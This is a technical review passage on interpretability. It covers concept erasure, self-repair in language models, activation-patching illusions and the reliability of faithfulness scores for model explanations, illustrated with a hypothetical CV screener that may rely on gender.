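In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a model with 7 billion parameters complete 1,209 factual statements, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output for other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit, or score, with how far the logit fell when they disabled that layer.

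When the researchers disabled middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before. In others, MLP layers that normally lowered the leading answer's score lowered it less. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Whether compensation misleads an erasure test depends on how the compensation works. Suppose gender adds 1 point to a candidate's score through one route, and a later layer always subtracts 0.7 in response. Erasing gender removes both contributions and lowers the score by 0.3, which is correct because gender's net effect was 0.3.

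Now suppose there is no such subtraction, but a backup component becomes active after the erasure and uses gender information from elsewhere to add 0.7 to the score. The score again falls by 0.3, although gender had contributed a full point, so the test underestimates the model's reliance on gender.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case of backup components in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for copying the right name to the output. The logit of "Mary" normally exceeds that of "John" by 2.57, and disabling all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Disabling the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.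 A tester who disabled only the three main heads would greatly underestimate their importance.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components are counterweights that were active all along. To distinguish the two explanations, they reduced a signal gradually instead of removing it all at once. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to every reduction.

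Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models on judging whether statements were true or false. Of 81 internal directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a detectable response roughly proportional to the signal's strength, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the GPT-2 example, seven of the ten heads they could test were also counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well, although the researchers note that other smooth curves might too.

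If they are right, some of the apparent repair is no reason to distrust an erasure test. But they chose the directions in the four models because those directions were linked to words for true and false, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

Compensation varies too much for a tester to correct for it by multiplying the result by a fixed factor. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads in several model families while the models processed ordinary text. Compensation was usually partial, varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

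Some of the compensation came from normalisation, a step that rescales each representation to a standard size before the model computes its output. Disabling a head usually makes the representation shorter, so normalisation enlarges everything that remains, including whatever else supports the same answer. On average, this made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution in many layers. Projecting out a concept also shortens a representation, so an erasure test can have the same effect.

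Compensation also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled name-copying heads in six Pythia models, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They compared the models at the point where the disabled heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits to the correct name's lead. The smallest model (410 million parameters) made up for the whole loss, and the lead ended about 0.05 logits higher than before. In the largest (12 billion parameters), about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. A tester who looked only at the output would conclude that the heads mattered in the large model but not in the small one, although their direct contribution was the same.

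These experiments disabled components or changed the signals in them, but did not erase a concept from the whole representation. McGrath and colleagues listed as an open question whether a Hydra effect also exists for features. An eraser that removed a concept from every token would also prevent backup components from using it, unless they could use a hidden proxy.

### One direction removed at all 80 layers

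Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removed a direction from all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. The direction concerned the model's tendency to ask a clarifying question instead of answering when a request had a mildly inappropriate premise, such as an unkind message to draft. This is a behaviour of the model rather than a property of the input.

Jalal-Kamali split 100 such requests into two halves and used one half to compute a direction at layer 40, which was the average representation before a clarifying question minus the average before other responses. Jalal-Kamali then projected this direction out at all 80 layers, so that no later layer could add it back, and tested the model on the other half. Jalal-Kamali repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

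| Clarifying questions in 50 requests | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 21 | 23 |
| Behaviour's direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

The direction clearly mattered, but some of the behaviour remained in both tests. Later layers could have restored it along a different direction, but not along the same one, because the projection set that component to zero every time. Henry found that the direction for a concept rotates from layer to layer, and Jalal-Kamali removed the layer-40 direction everywhere. The estimate of the direction was also imprecise, since the directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.82. The model may also have used other directions or nonlinear information from the start.

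Concept scrubbing would deal with a rotating direction, but at the risk of the wider damage seen in the Pythia models.

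## Whether the model uses what the eraser left behind

A new probe that recovers an erased concept shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. In the earlier example of the vector (*a*, *b*, *ab*), LEACE erases the concept *c* by setting the third coordinate to zero. If a model outputs only the third coordinate, its output after erasure is 0 for every input, so the test correctly shows that it relied on *c*. If a model instead outputs |*a* + *b*| − 1, erasure doesn't change its output. Probe scores can't distinguish these two models because their erased vectors are the same, and a small neural network can recover *c* perfectly from those vectors.

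In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier critics tested whether someone could train a classifier to use the information left after erasure, whereas an erasure test is meant to show what an existing model already does. The same objection can be raised against the leakage that Avitan and colleagues measured after LEACE. Kumar and colleagues are an exception among the earlier critics because they kept their classifiers frozen, but they demonstrated damage to other information rather than use of what the eraser left.

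The model may not use the nonlinear information that the eraser leaves behind. During training, its representations also contain the concept in linear form, which is easier to use, so the model gains little from learning to use a harder form as well. But it could still use the nonlinear information, because trained models do have redundant routes, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and the next layer may turn nonlinear information in a middle layer into linear form.

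### Removing a concept and flipping it

Canby and colleagues studied how BERT fills the blank in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb should be "locks" because the subject, "boy", is singular, regardless of the number of the nearer noun, "keys". They tried to change the subject's number in BERT's representation of the blank without changing the other noun's number.

INLP and R-LACE remove the subject's number. The other four methods are counterfactual interventions, which change a representation to encode the opposite value. AlterRep starts with the same classifiers as INLP. Suppose singular subjects have positive components along a classifier's direction and plural subjects have negative ones. If a singular subject has a component of 2, INLP sets it to 0, and AlterRep sets it to a negative number whose size the tester chooses.

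The other three methods (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) come from research on fooling classifiers. Each adjusts the representation, within a fixed limit per coordinate, until a neural network probe for the subject's number predicts the opposite value.

Flipping a concept lets a tester predict how the model's output should change, as well as whether it should. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, used AlterRep to change whether BERT treated a blank as inside or outside a relative clause. In "the skater that the officers love ___ happy", the blank is outside the clause, so the verb should agree with "skater". If a flip makes BERT treat the blank as inside, BERT should wrongly make the verb agree with "officers" more often. If both nouns are plural, the flip should make no difference. The researchers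 also ran the intervention on ten random subspaces as a control.

Canby and colleagues scored the methods with validation probes, which they trained on unmodified representations and then applied to modified ones. They balanced the training data so that the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent, which kept a probe for one from relying on the other. On unmodified representations, the probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun.

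- Completeness after a flip is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value. After a removal, the ideal is a probability *p* of 0.5 for each value, and completeness is 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|. A probe that is still 90% sure of one value therefore gives a score of 0.2.
- Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for the other noun, divided by the largest change possible. If the probability of "singular" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the largest possible change was 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.
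- Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability is close to zero.

These are the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Effect on the concept | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | flips it, linear | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
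| FGSM | flips it, nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | flips it, nonlinear | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | flips it, nonlinear | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | removes it, linear | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| R-LACE | removes it, linear | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.62% of the time. In most settings, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy to nearly zero, so the model chose the verb for the flipped number almost every time.

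The three nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers may encode grammatical number less linearly. If so, nonlinear remnants matter more in those layers, and results from the last layer, which is followed only by BERT's word-prediction step, provide little evidence about them.

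### What a low completeness score means

INLP scores 0.331 on completeness and AlterRep scores 1.000, although both use the same classifiers. AlterRep does everything that INLP does, then adds a new component along the directions that INLP zeroed out. Any nonlinear remnant that INLP leaves behind is therefore still there after AlterRep, so the difference in scores can't come from how much information each method leaves. AlterRep's perfect score means only that the probe relied on the new component rather than the remnant.

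Canby and colleagues attribute the low scores for removal to the fact that no natural input corresponds to an erased representation. Changing "boy" to "boys" flips the noun's number, but no English noun has its number "nullified". The validation probes were trained only on representations of real sentences, so their predictions on erased ones may mean little.

If this is right, it undermines the completeness scores for removal. A score of 0.331 means that the probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average, but the score doesn't depend on whether that value was correct. If the probe was usually correct, INLP had left usable information about number. If it was no better than chance, INLP may have removed everything, with the probe reacting unpredictably to an unfamiliar vector. Comparing the probe's predictions with the true values would separate the two cases.

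The choice of 0.5 as the ideal matters less. About 70% of the subjects in the test set are singular, so a probe that predicted this base rate for every sentence would score about 0.60, and the actual scores are far lower.

The erasure test has the same problem. The later layers of a frozen model have never received erased representations either, so the model's answer may change because the vector is unfamiliar rather than because the concept is missing. A validation probe is therefore a better stand-in for the frozen model than a fresh probe since, like the model, it has not adapted to the erasure.

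Flipping a concept's linear component can reveal that a model relies on it even when removing it does not. Suppose BERT predicts a singular verb when a score is positive. For a singular subject, the linear component contributes 5 and a nonlinear remnant contributes 0.5. INLP removes the linear component, but the remnant keeps the score positive at 0.5, so the answer stays the same. AlterRep changes the linear contribution to −5, which lowers the score to −4.5 and changes the answer.

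The near-total reversal of BERT's answers therefore shows only that the remnant is weaker than the component AlterRep adds, not that BERT ignores the remnant. Flipping also fails if the remnant is the stronger of the two. In the earlier example, the output was the third coordinate plus 3(|*a* + *b*| − 1). Reversing the third coordinate of (1, 1, 1) changes the output from 4 to 2, and the decision is still yes.

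### The same measures on larger models

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied these measures to Llama-3-8B and to Pythia-70M, which is smaller than BERT. They also introduced HDMI, a method that doesn't use a probe. To change a subject from singular to plural, HDMI changes the representation to raise the model's own score for "are" and lower its score for "is". On sentences from the collection that Canby and colleagues used, the last-layer results were as follows.

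| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |
| AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |
| FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 | 0.439 | 0.996 | 0.610 |

AlterRep still flipped the concept almost completely in Pythia, but it damaged information about the other noun much more than it had in BERT. The comparison covers only methods that flip a concept, so it does not show whether INLP and R-LACE would score as badly in larger models as they did in BERT.

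HDMI steers a model well but is a poor test of an explanation, because at the last layer it adds a multiple of the difference between the output weights for "are" and those for "is". This moves the output towards "are" whatever the model normally bases its choice on. Khorasani and colleagues therefore judge HDMI by validation probes and not by the output. If a tester used the same method to turn a screener's no into a yes, the changed answer would not show that gender had played any part.

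### Moral judgments survive removal

Two studies from 2026 removed a direction from frozen models and measured the models' own behaviour. Their results don't depend on what a new probe can learn, but they support opposite conclusions.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied whether language models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of value. Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water projects.

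To find out whether moral information caused such ratings, the researchers computed a moral direction from 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones. They first projected it out at every token of a layer, but this had no reliable effect even on the models' moral ratings. They then subtracted the component twice, which reverses it:

r − 2(r · u)u

Reversal in Qwen's middle layers did lower the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's, from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation between its ratings of economic value and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change.

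A tester who had only removed the direction would have concluded that it played no part. Cho and colleagues are not certain why removal had so little effect, and suggest that models may represent morality redundantly or especially strongly. Their use of correlation to measure the effect could also explain part of the result. Suppose *m* is how moral an action is, and a model rates the action 4*m*, with 3*m* coming from the direction and *m* from elsewhere. Removing the direction leaves a rating of *m*, which still correlates perfectly with how moral the action is. Reversing it gives −3*m* + *m* = −2*m*, and the correlation becomes −1. A measure that depends only on correlation can therefore miss a large loss if a small part of the signal remains.

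Whatever the explanation, the moral ratings after removal must have come from what the removal left behind, because the researchers edited every token at a given layer and later layers receive no other input. This is direct evidence that a frozen model can use leftover information. However, the eraser was weak, since it removed only one direction, estimated from 96 sentences. The leftover information may well have been linear, so LEACE, fitted to more data, might have removed it.

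### A previous answer does not survive removal

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) found almost the opposite in 22 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. He asked each model pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. He inserted the first answer himself, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and measured how much the switch changed the odds of a yes to the second question.

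Armstrong removed the direction given by the average difference between the representations of "Yes" and "No" at the first answer. He did this by setting the component along this direction to its average value in ordinary text, at every token and across a band of layers. In the 19 models with instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), only 6% of the effect remained on average, and never more than 15%. When he removed a random direction instead, essentially all of the effect remained on average. If the models had been able to use a hidden proxy for the first answer, much more of the effect should have survived removing the Yes/No direction.

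Removing the direction could have a larger effect than removing a random one because it damages the model in general. In Gemma-2-27B, the removal raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, to 15 times its normal level. Armstrong traced most of this damage to the first token of the text, which receives a large share of the attention in many models. When he left that token unedited, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 models, and at most 14% of the effect remained. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for most models. The direction was not specific to earlier answers, though. Removing it flipped 34% of Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no answers to single questions, so it also carries some of the model's general tendency to say yes.

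The contrast with the moral direction is probably partly due to how much of the model each study edited. Cho and colleagues edited one layer at a time. When Armstrong removed the direction from only one token at one layer, between 16% and 88% of the effect remained in the instruction-tuned models, because later tokens already carried some of the information.

The concepts also differ in how much of the text reveals them. Armstrong's two conversations are identical except for one word, so nothing else in the text reveals the first answer, whereas almost every word of a sentence about abandoning children bears on its morality. A candidate's gender is closer to the morality example when many parts of a CV hint at it, so Armstrong's result gives little reassurance about a CV screener.

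### Interventions that open an unused pathway

A changed output can also mislead, because an intervention may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this for activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one input into the run on another. The paper's smallest example is a network that takes a number *x*, computes the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which always equals *x*.

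The first coordinate varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries *x* to the output. Patching from an input of 3 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, just as if the input had been 3. The patched direction seems to carry *x*, although the network doesn't normally use either coordinate.

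With a small change to the example, this could produce a false verdict about gender. Let the hidden state be (*g*, 0, *e*), where *g* is gender and *e* is experience, and keep the same output rule. The output is *e*, so this screener ignores gender. Projecting out the same direction turns the state into (*g*/2, −*g*/2, *e*), and the output becomes *e* − *g*. The erasure has made the screener use gender, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the original screener used it too.

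LEACE would not choose that direction. It would remove only the first coordinate, because the second is constant and so does not covary with gender. The risk is greatest with methods that choose a direction for its effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used one such method, distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended.

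They tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, where the model has to track which name comes first. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead over the other name each patch removed, where 100% means the two names are tied.

| What the patch copies | In an MLP layer | In the token's representation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
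| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, copying one direction removed nearly half of the lead, whereas copying the whole layer's activity slightly increased it. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of that direction, most of the effect vanished, although the removal should have made no difference if the model used the direction. When they did the same in the token's representation, most of the effect remained. They argue that such representations, where erasers usually operate, are less prone to the illusion.

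Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general account. They prove that when a change in a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect on the output. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective of DAS, so that it aimed to match the effect of copying the whole state instead of seeking the strongest possible effect. They note that other researchers dispute whether the pathway in GPT-2 is dormant, but their argument does not depend on this.

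Comparing a learned direction's effect with that of the whole state is a useful check, but it can miss an illusion. In the network that outputs *x*, copying the entire hidden state from an input of 3 also gives an output of 3, so the misleading direction's effect is no larger than the whole state's. When the whole state is copied, an equal and opposite effect along (1, −1, 0)/√2 cancels the effect of the misleading direction.

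### Maps that can find any algorithm

Erasers such as LEACE leave nonlinear remnants of a concept. Finding a remnant with a nonlinear map, flipping it, and seeing the output change would do little to show that the model uses the remnant. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted nonlinear map can perfectly match any algorithm to any neural network. In the paper's experiments, interventions through such maps almost always produced the outputs that an algorithm predicted, even in networks with random weights that had not learned the task.

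The map can work like a lookup table. One of the conditions is that different inputs lead to different internal states, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from the state, label it with whatever variable the algorithm uses, and translate a changed label back into a state that produces the required output. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

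The maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments also worked on new examples, so testing on held-out data does not solve the problem. They recommend linear maps if there is reason to think that the model encodes the concept linearly. Otherwise, they see no alternative to trading off a map's accuracy against its complexity. This makes hidden proxies difficult to test, because a linear map cannot flip a nonlinear remnant, and an unrestricted map can appear to flip a remnant that the model never uses.

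### Swapping what remains

A better experiment would move the remnant, unchanged, from one input to another. Armstrong has run a similar experiment. For the CV screener, the proposed experiment would work as follows.

1. Take pairs of CVs that differ only in the words that indicate gender and have the same number of tokens. Let *r_w* and *r_m* stand for the representations of the woman's and the man's CV at the chosen layer, across all tokens.
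2. Apply the eraser *g* to both.
3. Run the later layers on the woman's erased representations, then replace these with the man's and run the layers again.
4. Divide the change in output by the change without erasure:

share used = [B(g(r_m)) − B(g(r_w))] / [B(r_m) − B(r_w)]

If the share is near 0, the model does not use what the eraser left, even if a new probe can read it well. If the share is near 1, the eraser has removed almost nothing that the model uses. In the earlier example with two routes, the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) give outputs of 4 and −4 before erasure and 3 and −3 after it, so the share is 6/8, or 75%. For a model that outputs only the third coordinate, the share is 0.

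The swap needs no new probe or learned map, so it can't introduce a new pathway to the desired answer. Both runs use erased representations, so any general tendency of the model to answer yes or no to unfamiliar vectors largely cancels out. The job is the same in both CVs, so it can't be a proxy for gender.

Without any erasure, the matched pairs already show whether the screener uses gender on CVs that a tester can edit reliably. The swap checks the eraser on those CVs before the tester relies on it for others, where the signs of gender are too scattered to edit. The check has to use a decision that gender is known to affect, because the share is meaningless if the unerased outputs barely differ.

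A variant leaves the erased part in place. The tester gives the later layers the man's remnant together with the part that the eraser would have removed from the woman's representation:

g(r_m) + (r_w − g(r_w))

In his closest experiment, Armstrong took the difference between "Yes" and "No" at the first answer, split it into its component along the shared direction and a remainder, and added only the remainder to the "No" conversation. In the instruction-tuned models, this reproduced between −3% and 16% of the effect, compared with 13% to 87% for the full difference. Gemma-2-27B was an exception, with the remainder reproducing 15% of the effect and the full difference only 25%. Armstrong edited only one token at one layer. He also estimated the direction from questions on other topics, so the remainder may include linear information that a better eraser would have removed.

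Running the test both with and without the rest of the concept would also reveal backup components. If the output changes with the remnant in both cases, the model normally uses that information. If it does so only when the rest of the concept is missing, the model uses the remnant because of the erasure.

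## What incomplete erasure does to faithfulness scores

A faithfulness score combines the results of many removals into one number. When a removal is incomplete, the score can be too high or too low, depending on what the explanation claims. A false claim that gender played no part can pass the test, as described earlier. But if a screener's explanation correctly cites experience and the test fails to detect that experience mattered, a true explanation gets a low score. Most removal-based scores test concepts that an explanation cites, so incomplete erasure tends to make models look less faithful than they are.

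### Features shared by the reasoning and the answer

Wang and colleagues measure whether a model's direct answer depends on internal features that its written reasoning also activates. The model answers each question twice, once directly and once after its reasoning, and they keep the questions on which the two answers agree. At the position of the answer, a sparse autoencoder splits the representation into a small number of active features, out of thousands that it has learned, and a remainder that it cannot account for. The features that are active both times form the shared set. The score is

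Δp = P(y | r) − P(y | r′)

Here *y* is the model's answer, *r* is the representation in the direct pass, and *r′* is *r* without the contribution of the shared features. A high Δp means the direct answer depends on the shared features, while a value near zero may indicate after-the-fact rationalisation.

One low-scoring example is a question about what a student should measure to find out which soil a plant grows best in. In its reasoning, Gemma-2-2B rejected every option as unrelated to the question, but it then chose the height of the plants. Δp was 0.18, compared with an average of 0.48 for this model on the same set of science questions.

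A hidden proxy can also cause a low Δp, because the subtraction leaves the remainder and all the other features in place, and any of them could serve as a proxy. Three of the study's controls remove other active features instead of the shared ones, matching either the number of features or the size of the edit. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, these removals lowered Qwen3-8B's answer probability by 0.14 to 0.17, compared with 0.64 for the shared features. General damage therefore probably does not explain most of the high score, but these controls do not address hidden proxies.

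A completeness check removes features beyond the shared set. Wang and colleagues call the additional effect negligible, which is fair for Qwen3-8B, where Δp changed by 0.028, but in Llama-3.1-8B it changed by 0.068, nearly half of that model's average of 0.145. The check also covers only features that the autoencoder represents, so it cannot detect a proxy outside them.

Another experiment kept the shared features and discarded the rest. On average, this fully restored the answer probability, so the model does not need the rest when the shared features are present. It may still be able to use the rest when the shared features are absent, which is the situation Δp measures.

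Llama does seem to have such alternatives. When Wang and colleagues kept an equally large random selection of its active features, they recovered 92% to 94% of the answer probability, compared with 8% to 13% in Qwen3-8B. This is partly because about 70% of Llama's active features are shared, so a random selection includes many of them. But sharing doesn't fully explain the difference, since at least half of Qwen3-8B's active features are also shared. If many different sets of features can support Llama's answer, its low Δp is weak evidence of rationalisation.

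Δp can also be too high. Some shared features are active on more than 90% of questions, so they probably reflect the multiple-choice format more than the reasoning about a particular question. When Wang and colleagues removed only the other shared features, the effect on LogiQA fell from 0.20 to 0.06 in Llama and stayed the same in the Qwen3 models.

### Scoring the concepts that an explanation names

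Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, test each concept that a model's explanation names. If the explanation names *p* concepts and *I*(*c*) is the measured importance of concept *c*, the score is the share of concepts with positive importance:

F = (1/p) × (number of named concepts with I(c) > 0)

For text classification, a second language model lists the concepts in the explanation. For each one, Bhan and colleagues compute the difference between the average representations of texts with and without the concept. They subtract this vector at the last token, multiplied by a number λ that they vary from 0 to 1, and fit a straight line to the probability of the original answer. The slope of the line is the importance, and they set it to zero if it is not statistically significant. (As printed, the formula would give a negative importance to a concept whose removal lowers the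 probability, so the sign is presumably reversed in practice.)

The subtraction is described as concept erasure, but it does not meet the usual standards for it. Subtracting one vector from every text's representation would leave the gap between texts with and without the concept as large as before. Subtracting it only from texts that contain the concept moves their average to that of the other texts when λ is 1. The concept also remains at all the earlier tokens, and later layers can copy it back from there.

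The significance test guards against chance changes in the probability, but not against hidden proxies. Bhan and colleagues intervene only in layers where a linear probe detects the concept reasonably well, but their main text doesn't report probing for it again after the subtraction. A concept could therefore count as unimportant because the model still had access to it.

One test for two-step questions looks for the intermediate answer in the model's internal states instead of removing it. For example, to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman. The explanation scores 1 if the person it names appears when a tool translates those states into words, and 0 otherwise. This avoids incomplete erasure but has the same weakness as probing, because a model may represent Bergman without using that representation to reach the answer.

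### Deletion curves

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, explain image classifiers with concepts that an algorithm finds, such as a rabbit's fur or head. The algorithm approximates each representation as a sum of 25 concept vectors, and a penalty keeps the classifier's predictions on this sum close to its predictions on the original. To score an explanation, they delete the concepts in order of importance and track the classifier's accuracy. The score is the area over the resulting curve:

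C-Del = 1 − average accuracy over the course of the deletion

A higher score means that accuracy falls sooner. Deleting concepts cumulatively reduces one problem with hidden proxies. Suppose a classifier can recognise a rabbit from either its fur or its head. Deleting either concept alone changes nothing, but accuracy collapses once both are gone. If they are the two most important of the 25 concepts, accuracy falls one step later, which lowers the score by only 1/25, or 0.04.

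This works only for proxies on the list. The classifier might also be able to recognise a rabbit from the part of the representation that the 25 concepts leave out. If the tester passes only the sum of the concepts to the classifier, that part is missing from the start, so the test cannot show whether the classifier normally uses it.

Bhusal and colleagues also report an insertion score, which measures how quickly accuracy recovers as they add concepts to a blank representation. For the image classifier ResNet-34 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, FACE scored 0.971 for insertion but only 0.635 for deletion. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, FACE scored 0.891 for deletion. Bhusal and colleagues attribute the low CelebA deletion score to the dataset's four classes, and suggest that removing concepts may not fully disrupt such simple decisions.

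Much of the gap could come from guessing. If CelebA's four classes are equally common, a classifier that gives every photograph the same answer is right 25% of the time. Even if the first deletion destroyed all useful information, the score on CelebA could not be much above 0.75, whereas on ImageNet it could be close to 1. FACE reached about 85% of this limit on CelebA and 89% on ImageNet.

### Unlearning the steps of the reasoning

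Tutek and colleagues introduced a score in 2025 that changes the model's weights instead of its representations. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the tester splits the written reasoning into *T* steps, trains the model to forget the knowledge behind one step, and asks the question again. After repeating this for every step, the tester computes

score = (number of steps whose unlearning changes the answer) / T

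Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.22 on LogiQA. A low score could mean that the steps played little part in the answer, or that the model reached the same answer from related knowledge. For example, a model that has forgotten that penguins cannot fly may still know that they use their wings as flippers. The score also ignores changes in confidence, so an answer whose probability falls from 95% to 55% counts as unaffected. Training can also damage unrelated abilities, which would raise the score if it changed the answer.

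Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between this score and Δp, and a correlation of about 0.10 between Δp and scores computed by editing the written reasoning. They conclude that the scores capture different aspects of faithfulness. Weak correlations would also arise if the scores measured the same thing but each missed different effects.

### How missed effects add up

In an invented example, explanations name 100 concepts, and the model used 60 of them. One test detects half of those 60 and wrongly reports an effect for 10% of the other 40. A better test detects 95% of the 60 and has the same false-alarm rate.

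| | 50% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Used, effect detected | 30 | 57 |
| Used, effect missed | 30 | 3 |
| Not used, effect reported | 4 | 4 |
| Not used, no effect reported | 36 | 36 |
| Wrong "no effect" verdicts | 30 of 66 (45%) | 3 of 39 (8%) |
| Score (share with an effect) | 34% | 61% |

With the weaker test, nearly half of the "no effect" verdicts are wrong, and a score that should be 60% comes out at 34%. Verdicts that a concept did have an effect are more reliable, with 4 of 34 wrong.

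The share of "no effect" results that are wrong also depends on how often the explanations are true. If the model had used 90 of the 100 concepts, the weaker test would miss 45 of them and correctly find no effect for 9 of the other 10, so 83% of its "no effect" results would be wrong. Testers should therefore be especially suspicious of the test when a mostly faithful model appears to give an unfaithful explanation.

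If *π* is the true share of used concepts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the expected score is

F = πd + (1 − π)f

and a tester who knows *d* and *f* can solve for the true share:

π = (F − f) / (d − f)

With a score of 34%, this gives (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 60%, the correct answer. But a tester who mistakenly believes the detection rate is 80% would get 34%. The correction requires an accurate estimate of *d*, and a linear probe that fails to find the concept after erasure does not provide one.

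### When the measured effect is too large

If incomplete erasure changes the output, the model relied on the concept at least that much only if two conditions hold. The eraser must damage nothing else, and the part of the concept it misses must not affect the output in the opposite direction to the part it removes.

Suppose gender lowers a woman's score by 5 points through one route and raises it by 4 through another, for a net effect of −1. Complete erasure would raise her score by 1 point. Blocking only the first route would raise it by 5, five times the true effect. Blocking only the second would lower it by 4, and the tester would wrongly conclude that being a woman had helped her.

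Even when the measured effect is a lower bound, it can be far below the true effect, especially if the score uses probabilities. Suppose a model has two possible answers, and a concept supplies all the evidence for one of them, giving it log-odds of 5, or a probability of 99.3%. Removing the concept completely would lower the probability to 50%. Removing half of the evidence lowers the log-odds to 2.5, but the probability only to 92.4%, which is 14% of the full drop. Counting changed answers is cruder still. In the earlier example, erasure shrank every output by 25% without changing a decision.

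### Comparing models and layers

Scores can differ because a concept is easier to remove in one case than in another. In another invented example, two models each name 100 concepts, and the false-alarm rate is again 10%.

| | Concepts used | Detection rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40% | 34% |
| Model B | 50 | 90% | 50% |

Model A's explanations are more faithful, but Model B gets the higher score because its concepts are easier to erase.

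Incomplete erasure may have affected some of NeuroFaith's results. On news articles that the models classified correctly, Gemma-2's average faithfulness score was 54.6% with 2 billion parameters, 96.0% with 9 billion, and 74.0% with 27 billion. Bhan and colleagues take this as evidence that faithfulness does not rise steadily with model size. However, Henry found that removing a single direction had almost no effect in Gemma-2-2B, apparently because that model spreads concepts over many directions. Bhan and colleagues also subtract a single direction per layer, so the smallest model's low score may partly reflect weak erasure. Weak erasure cannot fully explain the results, because on legal documents the smallest model had the highest score of the three (58.9%, compared with 56.0% and 53.0%).

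Δp has a similar problem. Its average on LogiQA was 0.642 for Qwen3-8B and 0.145 for Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen's autoencoder uses 100 active features for each representation and Llama's uses about 18. Removing the shared set therefore took out about 61 features from Qwen and 13 from Llama.

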